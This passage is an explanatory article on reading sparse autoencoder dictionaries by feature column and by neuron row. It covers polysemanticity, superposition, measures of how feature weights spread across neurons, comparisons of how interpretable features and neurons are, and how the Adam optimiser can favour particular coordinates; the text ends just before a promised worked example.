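# Reading a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by feature and by neuron

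## The dictionary as a table of features and neurons

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few recurring patterns. These patterns are called features, and the numbers that define them form a table called the dictionary. When the SAE is trained on a layer of neurons, the table has a column for each feature and a row for each neuron, and each entry is the weight of one feature's contribution to one neuron. A column shows how a feature is spread across the layer, while a row shows which features make up a neuron's value. The two readings use the same numbers but can give very different impressions of the layer, which is partly why researchers still disagree about whether neurons or features are the better unit for explaining a model.

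### Neurons and what they respond to

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately. They multiply the residual vector by a matrix to get a longer hidden vector, apply a nonlinear function to each number in it, and multiply the result by a second matrix to return to the residual width. A neuron is one number in the hidden vector, taken after the nonlinearity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer model with a residual stream 128 numbers wide and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. The model uses the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero and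 leaves other numbers unchanged.

Many newer models use a gated MLP, where each neuron's activation is a product. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write it as a = σ(g)·u, where g and u are two different weighted sums of the layer's input and σ is the nonlinearity. The activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and flipping its sign reverses the direction of the neuron's contribution to the layer's output. They therefore count each gated neuron as two units, one per sign, but otherwise leave the definition of a neuron unchanged.

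Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In the 512-neuron model, one neuron responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the older image classifier Inception v1, a single neuron responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Shabalin and Piotrowski scored neurons of the language model Gemma 3 4B on how distinguishable a unit's activating examples are, and compared them with the features of a transcoder, a wide, sparsely active network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. The neurons scored about as well as the transcoder features on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse on examples drawn from the full range of activation. A neuron can thus appear to respond to one thing in its top examples and still be polysemantic over the rest of its range.

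The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes as a layer representing more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets its own direction in the space of neuron values, that is, its own combination of neurons. A space with 512 dimensions holds at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. When one feature is active, the features whose directions overlap with it appear slightly active too. This interference seldom occurs if most features are absent from most inputs, so the extra capacity can be worth the noise.

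Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features each lie along their own neuron and their directions are then rotated together by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so they don't overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this case to argue for a definition based on the directions. Under their definition, features are in superposition when their directions overlap but a single decoder can still recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy.

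Bricken and colleagues give a different counterexample, which involves no rotation. A model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the four features, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, so the polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.69. They also trained models in which neurons typically activated alone, and found that the neurons were still polysemantic.

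### The autoencoder

An SAE for an MLP layer takes the vector x of neuron values on one token and computes two things:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)

x ≈ b + Df

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset b, multiplies by a matrix W_e, adds a second offset b_e and sets negative results to zero. The result, f, lists one activation per feature. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the neuron values by adding up the columns of the dictionary matrix D, each scaled by its feature's activation. D has a row for each of the layer's n neurons and a column for each of the SAE's m features, and m is generally larger than n.

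Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce a loss averaged over many tokens:

loss = ‖x − b − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations times a constant λ, and it pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Every column of D must also have length 1, meaning that its squared entries add up to 1. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by lengthening the columns and scaling down the activations to match.

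Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this form on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. The one they studied most closely has 4,096 features. Its dictionary is a table of 512 rows and 4,096 columns, with a little over two million entries.

The encoder matrix W_e also links every feature with every neuron, but the information it holds is somewhat different from D's. The encoder has to detect a feature while ignoring similar ones. Bricken and colleagues found that when features have similar dictionary columns, their encoder weights point further apart, which reduces confusion between them. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication appears with their paper, measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder weights, where 1 would mean identical directions. D is the right table for finding what a feature contributes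 to the neurons.

The literature uses "feature" in two senses. In the superposition hypothesis, a feature is something the model itself represents. In an SAE, it is a learned unit with an activation on each token and a column in D, and it may or may not match something the model represents. From here on, the word has the second sense unless the context is superposition. The two senses differ in practice. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

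### Columns and rows

Column i of the dictionary belongs to feature i. When that feature has activation f_i on a token, it adds f_i·D_ki to each neuron k, always in the same proportions across neurons. The squared entries of a column add up to 1. A column that affects only one neuron therefore has a single entry of 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere, while one spread evenly over 512 neurons has entries of size 1/√512, about 0.044. Entries can be negative even in a ReLU layer, where neuron values never are, because a negative entry subtracts from what the offset and the other active features contribute to the neuron.

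Row k belongs to neuron k, and it comes from writing out one line of the decoder:

x_k ≈ b_k + Σ_i D_ki f_i

The neuron's value is its offset plus the sum of each feature's activation times its weight on that neuron. A row may have thousands of nonzero weights, but only a few features are active on any one token, so only a few terms in the sum are nonzero. No constraint fixes a row's norm, so total weight can differ a good deal between neurons.

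The row shows how the SAE reconstructs the neuron's value. The model itself computes that value by applying the neuron's input weights to the residual stream and passing the result through the nonlinearity. The SAE's reconstruction is also only approximate, and the row omits whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

### A dictionary with four neurons and six features

Four neurons can form six pairs. In this example, each pair is a feature with a weight of 1/√2 (about 0.71) on each of its two neurons, so every column has length 1. The offset b is zero. Each column heading names the feature's two neurons.

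| | 1+2 | 1+3 | 1+4 | 2+3 | 2+4 | 3+4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Neuron 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Every column has two nonzero entries and every row has three. Neuron 1 responds equally to three unrelated things, so someone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic, and the same goes for the other three neurons. Reading the columns instead shows six features, each with a different pair of neurons.

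When feature 1+2 is active with strength 1 and the rest are inactive, the neuron values are (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). The dot product of this vector with each column is 1 for feature 1+2, ½ for the four features that share one neuron with it, and 0 for feature 3+4. The ½ values are interference. An encoder that doubles these products, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU returns 1 for feature 1+2 and 0 for the others, so at this strength it recovers all six feature values exactly from four neurons.

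With two active features things get harder. The next table gives the neuron values when both have strength 1.

| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1+2 and 1+3 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1+2 and 3+4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1+3 and 2+4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1+4 and 2+3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

When the two active features share a neuron, as in the first line, the values are enough to identify them, because no other combination of non-negative activations produces the same values. (The simple encoder above still gets this case wrong, because its threshold suits one active feature at a time.) When the two features have no neuron in common, three different pairs produce identical values, so no decoder can tell which pair was active. The L1 penalty doesn't distinguish the pairs either, since the activations sum to 2 for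 each. The same values and the same sum also result when all six features are active at one third.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on how often it occurs. If each of the six features is active on 1 token in 100, independently of the others, then about 570 tokens in 10,000 have exactly one active feature, and about 3 in 10,000 have only an ambiguous pair active. Shi and colleagues give a smaller example of the same problem, with three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane. A ReLU decoder exactly recovers any feature that is active alone, but if all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the result is indistinguishable from no feature being active.

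Overlapping sets of neurons do arise in trained networks, at least in small ones. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) studies networks that learn logical formulas and proposes that each feature has a code, a set of neurons that all carry out the same computation. In its introductory example, a hand-built network, the feature "x₃ and x₆ are both true" has neurons 4 and 10 as its code. Both compute ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is positive only when both inputs are 1. Codes for different features may share neurons, which makes the neurons polysemantic, but the computation still works as long as the overlaps are small. For some of their trained networks, Adler and colleagues recovered the complete codes from the weights alone. Most of this evidence comes from networks with a single hidden layer and true-or-false inputs, which are much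 simpler than a language model. It does show that ordinary training can produce features that are easy to read from sets of neurons even when the individual neurons are hard to interpret.

### Two kinds of sparsity

The "sparse" in sparse autoencoder means that f is sparse, with few features active on each token. This doesn't determine whether a column of D has few large entries or many. This report calls a feature neuron-sparse if its column is concentrated on a few neurons and neuron-dense if the column is spread over many. The six features above are modestly neuron-sparse, with two neurons each.

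Bricken and colleagues use "feature density" for the fraction of tokens on which a feature is active, which in their dictionaries is typically between one in a thousand and one in a million. The term is easy to confuse with the number of neurons on which the feature's column has weight. A feature active on one token in a million can have nonzero weight on every neuron in the layer, and a feature active on a large share of tokens can have all its weight on one neuron.

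The usual loss promotes only the first kind of sparsity, because its L1 penalty applies to the activations f and not to the dictionary D. D appears only in the reconstruction error and the length constraint, and neither depends on how a column distributes its weight among the neurons. For example, the columns (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) both have length 1, and a feature with activation 2 has the same L1 penalty with either.

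An SAE's loss does not favour the neuron directions over any others. If we rotate the whole space of neuron values for a trained SAE, applying the same rotation to x, b and every column of D and adjusting the encoder to match, all feature activations stay the same. The squared error, the penalty and the column lengths also stay the same, so the loss does not change. Yet a feature that used one neuron before the rotation may use all of them after it. If the columns of a real dictionary favour particular neurons, the reason must therefore lie in the activations or in the details of training. Most of the columns that researchers have measured are neuron-dense.

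### Where a neuron row exists

Researchers also train SAEs on the residual stream and on the output of the MLP layer, but the rows of those dictionaries do not correspond to neurons.

An MLP's hidden vector is distinctive because a nonlinearity acts on each of its coordinates separately. Elhage and colleagues call such a coordinate system a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for its directions. They consider a basis not privileged if one could apply an invertible transformation to the vectors, undo it in the weights that come next, and have an identical model. This works for word embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at a model's input, so coordinate 17 is no more meaningful there than any other direction. It fails for an MLP's hidden vector because applying a ReLU to rotated numbers gives a different result from rotating the numbers after the ReLU. A privileged basis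 can encourage features to line up with neurons, but it does not guarantee that they will.

The MLP's output comes after the second matrix, which mixes all the neurons together. In the model of Bricken and colleagues, that matrix turns 512 neuron values into 128 output values. Multiplying the matrix by a feature column gives the feature's effect on the residual stream. An output cannot in general be traced back to neuron values, because many different patterns of neuron values give the same output. A dictionary for the MLP's output therefore has no unique translation into neuron rows.

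In theory the residual stream's coordinates should be arbitrary, but in practice some of them stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains the mechanism with a thought experiment in which a network's parameters are rotated, the network is trained, and the rotation is undone. Plain stochastic gradient descent gives the same model as without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. So a row in a residual-stream dictionary can belong to an unusual coordinate, but it is still not a neuron's row, because no nonlinearity produced that coordinate's value.

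## Reading one feature across all neurons

### The Arabic-script feature

One feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary of Bricken and colleagues responds to Arabic script, which is used to write Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and other languages. They label it A/1/3450, for model A, training run 1, feature 3450. Only 0.13% of the model's training tokens are in Arabic script, but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature are. That share rises to 98% for activations above 5 and falls to 25% where the feature is barely active.

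Of the column's 512 weights, 27 have an absolute value of at least 0.1, and the three largest by absolute value are all negative. A negative weight subtracts from a neuron's value, so a search for this feature among the neurons that fire strongly on Arabic text would tend to miss the neurons with those three weights.

A random unit vector in 512 dimensions would have about 12 weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value, compared with this feature's 27. The entries of such a vector are approximately normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√512 ≈ 0.0442, so a weight of 0.1 is 0.1/0.0442 ≈ 2.26 standard deviations from zero. A normal variable falls at least that far from zero, in either direction, with probability 0.0236, which gives an expected count of 512 × 0.0236 ≈ 12.

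The Arabic feature has 27 large weights, more than twice as many as the 12 or so in a random vector. The squared weights in a column add up to 1, and each large weight contributes at least 0.01, so these 27 hold at least 27 × 0.01 = 27% of the total. The large weights in a random vector would hold about 16%. The other 485 neurons may hold up to 73% of the Arabic feature's total, so the feature is spread over many neurons, but less evenly than a random direction would be.

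Bricken and colleagues also checked that the Arabic script feature was not just a copy of a single neuron. They searched the 20 strongest examples for every neuron in the layer and found only one example containing Arabic script. Of that neuron's other 19 examples, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic. The neuron most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

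They got a similar result for a feature that responds to DNA sequences. The neuron with the highest weight in that feature's column has no DNA among its top examples, so the largest entry in a column can be a poor guide to what the feature is about. Neurons also differ in how strongly they typically fire, so a weight of 0.1 may be a big change for one neuron and a small one for another. Bricken and colleagues suggest this as a reason why, in a few early cases, a search by correlation found a similar neuron that was not among the column's largest weights.

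### Measuring the spread

Counting weights above 0.1 works for one feature, but the cutoff is arbitrary and its meaning changes with layer size. Three other measures are easier to compare. Here, d_k is the column's weight on neuron k, n is the number of neurons, and the squared weights add up to 1.

The simplest measure is the share of squared weight in the top neuron, or in the top ten. If the largest weight is 0.6, the top neuron has 36% of the squared weight.

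Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. Normally distributed numbers have a kurtosis of 3, and a set in which a few numbers lie far from the rest has a higher kurtosis. Many authors subtract 3 and report "excess kurtosis", which is zero for a normal distribution.

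The participation ratio, 1/Σd_k⁴, gives an effective number of neurons. If m neurons share the weight equally, each has a squared weight of 1/m. The fourth powers then add up to m × 1/m² = 1/m, so the ratio is m.

For a column whose weights average zero, the last two measures contain the same information. The average squared weight is 1/n and the average fourth power is Σd_k⁴/n, so

kurtosis = (Σd_k⁴/n) / (1/n)² = n Σd_k⁴

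and the participation ratio is n divided by the kurtosis. A random direction, with a kurtosis of 3, has a participation ratio of about n/3. That is 171 for a layer of 512 neurons, so even a column with no preference for any neuron scores well below n.

The table gives approximate values for five made-up columns in a layer of 2,048 neurons, treating the mean weight as zero.

| Column | Top neuron | Top ten | Kurtosis | Participation ratio |
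|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on one neuron | 100% | 100% | 2,048 | 1 |
| Equal weight on ten neurons | 10% | 100% | 205 | 10 |
| 10% on one neuron, the rest random | 10% | 14% | 23 | 89 |
| Random direction | 0.6% | 5% | 3 | 683 |
| Equal weight on all neurons, mixed signs | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1 | 2,048 |

The column with 10% of its squared weight on one neuron is neuron-dense by any ordinary standard, since 86% of its squared weight lies outside the top ten. But its kurtosis of 23 is far higher than chance would produce, because the kurtosis of a random direction with 2,048 entries is rarely more than a few tenths from 3. Applying a random rotation to the space of neuron values turns any column into a random direction, and its kurtosis drops to about 3. So when a dictionary's columns have much higher kurtosis than that in the neuron coordinates, the neuron basis must be privileged in some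 way, and even a neuron-dense feature can be evidence of this.

Kurtosis and the participation ratio both depend mostly on the few largest weights. A column with half its squared weight on one neuron has a participation ratio of at most 4, even if the other half is spread across the whole layer. It is safer to read both measures together with the shares.

### Nanda's count of dense and sparse features

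In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda (2023) computed these shares for a whole dictionary. His model also had one layer, but it had 2,048 neurons and used GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. He trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the neurons' activations over 2 billion tokens. He expected to find many neuron-sparse features, partly because only a small set of neurons fires on any given input, so single neurons or small clusters should make useful dictionary entries.

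For each feature, he plotted the top neuron's share of the squared weight against the share of the next nine, and drew boundaries around the rough clusters he saw.

| Class | Rule | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Top ten neurons together have less than 35% | 92.1% |
| One-neuron | Top neuron has more than 35%, next nine less than 10% | 3.9% |
| Roughly ten-neuron | Everything else | 4.0% |

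These percentages leave out the ultra-rare features, which Nanda defined as those active on fewer than one token in 10,000. They made up about 60% of his dictionary, and the ones he looked at were not interpretable. That leaves about 6,500 features, with roughly 260 in each of the two smaller classes. In the dictionary with the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues counted 4% of features as dead and 7% as ultra-rare, though their cutoff for ultra-rare was much lower. Nanda thought the difference might come from his cruder method of restarting unused features during training.

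"Dense" is a broad class here. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions has about 5% of its squared weight in its ten largest entries, and a feature can have almost seven times that share in ten neurons and still count as dense. The one-neuron class is also broad. A feature in it could have 36% of its squared weight on the top neuron, 9% on the next nine combined and 55% on the rest of the layer.

The kurtosis results add some detail that the classes leave out. Almost all the features had a higher kurtosis than a baseline of normally distributed random columns, and the highest values reached about 1,700, which corresponds to a participation ratio barely above 1. So most features are spread out but still favour some neurons over others. Neurons therefore matter to this dictionary, which the 92.1% alone could obscure.

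Nanda reported a training bug that left the decoder's columns with different lengths. He meant to keep every column at length 1, and he removed the part of each training update that would lengthen or shorten a column, but he did not then reset the lengths. He warned that this might have influenced his other results. Shares and kurtosis don't change when a column is multiplied by a constant, so the bug can't have distorted these measurements for any given column, but it may have changed which columns the training found.

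The SAE may also add noise. If the model's own feature used five neurons and the SAE learned that direction with small errors on the other 2,043, the column would look denser than the feature it represents. Nanda could not rule this out. He also did not test whether neuron-sparse features are easier to interpret than dense ones. Of the first eight features he examined outside the ultra-rare group, six seemed interpretable. One of them, dominated by a single neuron, responded to headlines and title case.

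How to interpret a dense column remains an open problem. Nanda could picture a single neuron as collecting evidence and firing above a threshold, and could perhaps extend that picture to fewer than ten neurons working together, but he had "no idea how to reason about" denser combinations. Shabalin and Piotrowski list a similar limitation in their 2026 work, which offers no way to understand diffuse combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons. There are also several competing explanations for why the weights spread out at all.

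### Why the count uses the decoder

Nanda ran his count on the decoder weights rather than the encoder weights because he expected the decoder to be closer to the direction in which the model represents the feature.

A two-neuron example shows how the encoder can depart from that direction. Suppose feature 1 has the column (1, 0) and feature 2 has the column (0.6, 0.8). If their activations are f₁ and f₂, the neuron values are f₁ + 0.6f₂ and 0.8f₂. To recover f₁, the encoder has to subtract 0.75 times the second value from the first, which cancels feature 2's contribution. Its weights for feature 1 are therefore (1, −0.75). Someone who read these weights as a list of the neurons that feature 1 uses would wrongly include neuron 2, to which feature 1 contributes nothing.

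The cosine similarity between feature 1's encoder weights and its column is 0.8. Nanda's median, which leaves out the ultra-rare features, is 0.5, though he also saw what looked like a second, smaller group of features near 0.75. A feature can have a value as low as 0.5 without any close neighbours, because small overlaps add up. 75 mutually perpendicular features, each with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the feature, would be enough if the encoder cancelled all of them exactly.

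In the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, three features have similar columns, but their encoder weights point further apart. Each feature responds to a different kind of base64 string, which is binary data written as text.

The encoder weights of Nanda's ultra-rare features nearly all point the same way. 97.5% of these features have a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average, and on one input 95% of them fired together. But their decoder columns point in many different directions, so someone reading the encoder would see one feature repeated thousands of times where the dictionary has thousands of unrelated columns. A second SAE trained from a different random start had a similar group with almost the same average encoder direction. Nanda couldn't explain what the direction meant.

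### From a column to output tokens

The column can also be used to calculate how a feature affects the model's predictions. Multiplying the column by the MLP's output matrix gives the feature's effect on the residual stream. Multiplying that effect by the unembedding, the matrix that converts the final residual vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, gives the feature's logit weights, which are the amounts by which it raises or lowers each logit. In a one-layer model, the only other step between the MLP and the logits is a normalisation, which Bricken and colleagues approximated with a linear function.

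For the Arabic feature, most tokens have logit weights near zero, but a small, separate group has large positive weights. These tokens are Arabic characters and fragments that combine to form them. Training the SAE didn't involve the output matrix or the unembedding, so the match between the text that activates the feature and the tokens it makes more likely is evidence that the model uses this direction, and that the SAE hasn't just picked up a pattern in the text.

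*Towards Monosemanticity* tested the calculation by intervening in the model. When the feature's contribution was subtracted from the neuron values and the rest of the model ran as usual, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, while its predictions of punctuation shared with other scripts got slightly better. The paper also held features at a fixed high value while the model generated text, and the text matched the features' interpretations. The feature doesn't need to be concentrated on a few neurons for any of this, because the calculation adds up all 512 weights.

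Some of a column's weight has no effect on the output. Nanda points out that his model's output matrix turns 2,048 neuron values into 512 numbers, so 75% of the dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on the output. A significant part of each column he measured lies in those dimensions. He suggested training SAEs on the MLP's output instead, to avoid using capacity on them.

In deeper models, the logit weights capture only the feature's direct path to the output, because later layers also process what the feature adds. A feature's effect can still be simpler to describe than what activates it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe an SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although its activating text has no simple description. They propose scoring such features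 by intervention. A second language model reads text generated with the feature turned up and text from an ordinary run, and the score is how much more plausible the proposed description is given the first text than given the second. They say that comparisons should hold the intervention's strength fixed, because any strong enough intervention can produce an obvious effect.

### How easily people can label features and neurons

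Much of the original case for reading features was that people can say what the features respond to. In a study by Bricken and colleagues, one author scored features and neurons from the one-layer model without knowing which were which. To avoid judging a unit only by its strongest examples, the study divided the range from zero to the unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and scored intervals separately. The annotator wrote an interpretation and gave points for confidence, for how well the strongly activating tokens and the logit weights fitted it, and for how specific it was, up to a maximum of 14. Across 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the annotator could not form any hypothesis.

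They then automated the comparison. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each unit from examples and used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. In a separate test, Claude used the same descriptions to judge whether a token was one of those the unit promotes most. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

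In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. They again found randomly chosen features more interpretable than randomly chosen MLP neurons. Because they trained the SAEs on the residual stream, their result concerns features as labelled units, and the dictionaries have no columns whose entries correspond to neurons.

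Later comparisons have been less favourable to features. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared public SAEs and transcoders with the neurons of the same models. They tested the neurons both as they are and in a thresholded form, which sets all but the ten strongest activations on each token to zero. One author also labelled 50 units of each kind from their ten strongest texts, without knowing where each unit came from. The table gives the results for a middle layer of each model. "Labelled" means that the annotator found either a surface pattern, such as a particular word, or a broader concept.

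| Unit | Automated score, Gemma 2 2B | Automated score, Llama 3.1 8B | Labelled out of 50, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 0.782 | 0.817 | 15 |
| Transcoder feature | 0.790 | not tested | 27 |
| Neuron | 0.710 | 0.751 | 14 |
| Neuron, ten strongest per token | 0.772 | 0.807 | 18 |
| Unit of a randomly initialised model | 0.679 | 0.656 | not tested |

Thresholding almost closes the gap in the automated score, but the gap is small partly because the scale is compressed. Ye and colleagues used a standard test described in *SAEBench* (2025). A language model writes a description of the unit, and a judge uses it to pick out the activating sequences from a set of 14. Ten of these are random, two are the strongest examples, and two are drawn in proportion to activation. If none of the random sequences activates the unit, a judge that picks nothing is right on ten of 14, or 71%. In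 that case the useful part of the scale starts near 0.71, and even units in a model with random weights score close to that. Random sequences probably do activate an ordinary neuron fairly often, so its baseline is less clear.

The human labels show the same thing more clearly. The annotator could not interpret 36 of the 50 neurons, which is roughly in line with the 2023 result. Nearly as many SAE features, 35, were also uninterpretable, so the difference from 2023 is mainly that these SAE features did worse, not that neurons did better. Transcoder features were easier to interpret, although more of their labels described surface patterns than broader concepts.

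The two human studies differ too much to compare directly. The 2023 SAE was trained on the neuron values of a one-layer model, and the 2025 SAEs on MLP outputs in much larger models. Each study relied on a single annotator from the research team. The 2025 annotator saw only the strongest examples. This should, if anything, have favored the neurons, because in Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison they fell behind only over the full range.

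The choice of examples affects the descriptions as well as the scores. Paulo and colleagues found that a language model given only the strongest examples tends to write a precise description that fails on weaker activations. Examples drawn evenly across the activation range can lead to a description too broad to be useful. A high score may therefore reflect a narrow description tested only on the strongest examples.

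How researchers pick the units also matters. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) looks only at units that respond to particular facts, and uses its own score. Features taken after the MLP scored about 0.6, roughly four times as much as neurons. A single fact can activate 20 or more neurons, but each unit was scored individually, so the larger number of neurons per fact did not lower their average. This result is hard to compare with the near-tie found by Ye and colleagues, who sampled units at random, but it suggests that features may have a bigger advantage when the aim is to find a unit for a specific item.

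Shabalin and Piotrowski's work on two-word phrases supports the same conclusion. For each of 1,500 phrases, they looked for the single unit whose activation best separated text containing the phrase from other text. Neurons averaged 0.988 on this measure, where 1 is perfect separation. The researchers then checked whether the example that activated the unit most strongly in a large sample of web text contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. A neuron can evidently detect a phrase well within a test set even when the phrase isn't a sensible label for it. The researchers warn that high accuracy on any such test doesn't establish that a unit represents the concept.

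The rate was higher, at 20.1%, for neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many MLPs but uses only some of them on each token, so it has far more neurons in total. How well a neuron can be labeled therefore depends on the model as well as the test.

Training can make an even larger difference. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model that keeps only its strongest neuron activations during training, rather than having them thresholded afterwards. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of 100 random neurons and used them to predict which of 20 new examples would activate each neuron. It got 86.6% right, which is 43% higher than for a conventional model with the same loss and implies that the conventional model's score was about 61%. Half the examples activated the neuron, so guessing would give 50%, and these figures can't be compared with those of Ye and colleagues.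 The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud noises, or the moral at the end of a story.

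## Why a feature's weights spread over many neurons

Four main explanations could account for why 92% of the features in Nanda's census were dense. First, the SAE's loss does not penalise spread. Second, each column reflects an average over many tokens, which picks up small shifts in every neuron. Third, the model itself may compute features with many neurons at once. Fourth, some of the weight may have no effect on the model, or may be noise from the SAE's training. More than one explanation can apply to the same column.

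### The loss in rotated coordinates

Rotating the neuron values and the SAE together leaves the loss unchanged. To verify this, let R be the rotation matrix, so that RᵀR is the identity, and make these replacements:

x → Rx, b → Rb, D → RD, W_e → W_eRᵀ

The encoder offset b_e stays as it is. The feature activations become

ReLU(W_eRᵀ(Rx − Rb) + b_e) = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e) = f

so they have not changed, and neither has the L1 penalty. The reconstruction error is also the same, because a rotation preserves lengths:

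‖Rx − Rb − RDf‖² = ‖R(x − b − Df)‖² = ‖x − b − Df‖²

For the same reason every column still has length 1.

Rotating the dictionary without also rotating the activations would usually make the reconstruction worse. The loss therefore constrains the dictionary's columns, but only through the activations. A preference for particular neurons can come from the activations or from a part of training that depends on the coordinates.

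The starting weights are one such part, but they have the opposite effect. Bricken and colleagues drew theirs from a uniform distribution, which has a kurtosis of 1.8, compared with 3 for a random direction. Their columns therefore began slightly more even than a random direction.

The optimiser is a more plausible cause. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs with Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step this ratio is 1 or −1 for every weight with a nonzero gradient, so all those weights move by the same amount. Suppose the gradient for a two-neuron column is (4, 3). Ignoring the overall sign, gradient descent moves the column along (4, 3), while Adam moves it along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the first axis points along the gradient, the gradient becomes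 (5, 0) and both methods move along it. This direction is (4, 3) in the original coordinates, so the rotation changes Adam's step but not gradient descent's.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measures this effect on a matrix-fitting problem. Reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs left Adam's path the same to within rounding error over the first 40 steps, while a general rotation changed the parameters by up to 91% of their size. Neither change altered gradient descent's path. The rotation also changed the matrix Adam fitted by about a third of its size, but over twelve problems the fits were not systematically better or worse.

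Adam is also sensitive to rotations of the data. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) points out that rotating a feedforward network's data amounts to rotating its parameters. In the paper's main example, even a small rotation usually left Adam's linear classifier further from the ideal boundary than gradient descent's. An SAE is a feedforward network too, so Adam can produce a different SAE when the neuron values it trains on are rotated.

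There is good evidence that Adam can create a preference for particular coordinates inside a language model. Elhage and colleagues ruled out layer normalisation and finite-precision arithmetic as causes of the residual stream's unusual coordinates. The follow-up post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent and found no such preference. Neither result concerns an SAE's dictionary, where Adam might make columns more concentrated or more even.

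*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) describes a procedure that could settle whether the columns' high kurtosis comes from Adam or from the activations. The weights stay in their usual coordinates, but each step rotates the gradient, applies Adam, and rotates the resulting update back. The rotation matrix for a whole network would be too large, so the paper uses an approximation. A dictionary would need only its neuron axis rotated, which takes a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix for Nanda's model. If the kurtosis stayed high, the activations would have to be the source, and if it fell to about 3, Adam would be.

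### Columns as averages

The decoder is easiest to analyse with the feature activations f held fixed. Choosing D to minimise the average of ‖x − b − Df‖² is then ordinary linear regression, with the solution

D = E[(x − b)fᵀ] E[ffᵀ]⁻¹

where E is the average over tokens. Each row of D is a separate regression that predicts one neuron's value, minus its offset, from all the feature activations. The regressions for different neurons don't interact, so a large weight on one neuron does nothing to reduce the weight on another.

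For a feature that never overlaps with any other, the formula reduces to

D_k = E[(x_k − b_k)f] / E[f²]

If the feature also has the same strength a whenever it is active, D_k is the neuron's average value on those tokens minus its offset, all divided by a. The column is therefore proportional to the average shift of the whole layer in the feature's context. The example below has four neurons, and its last column gives the weights scaled to length 1.

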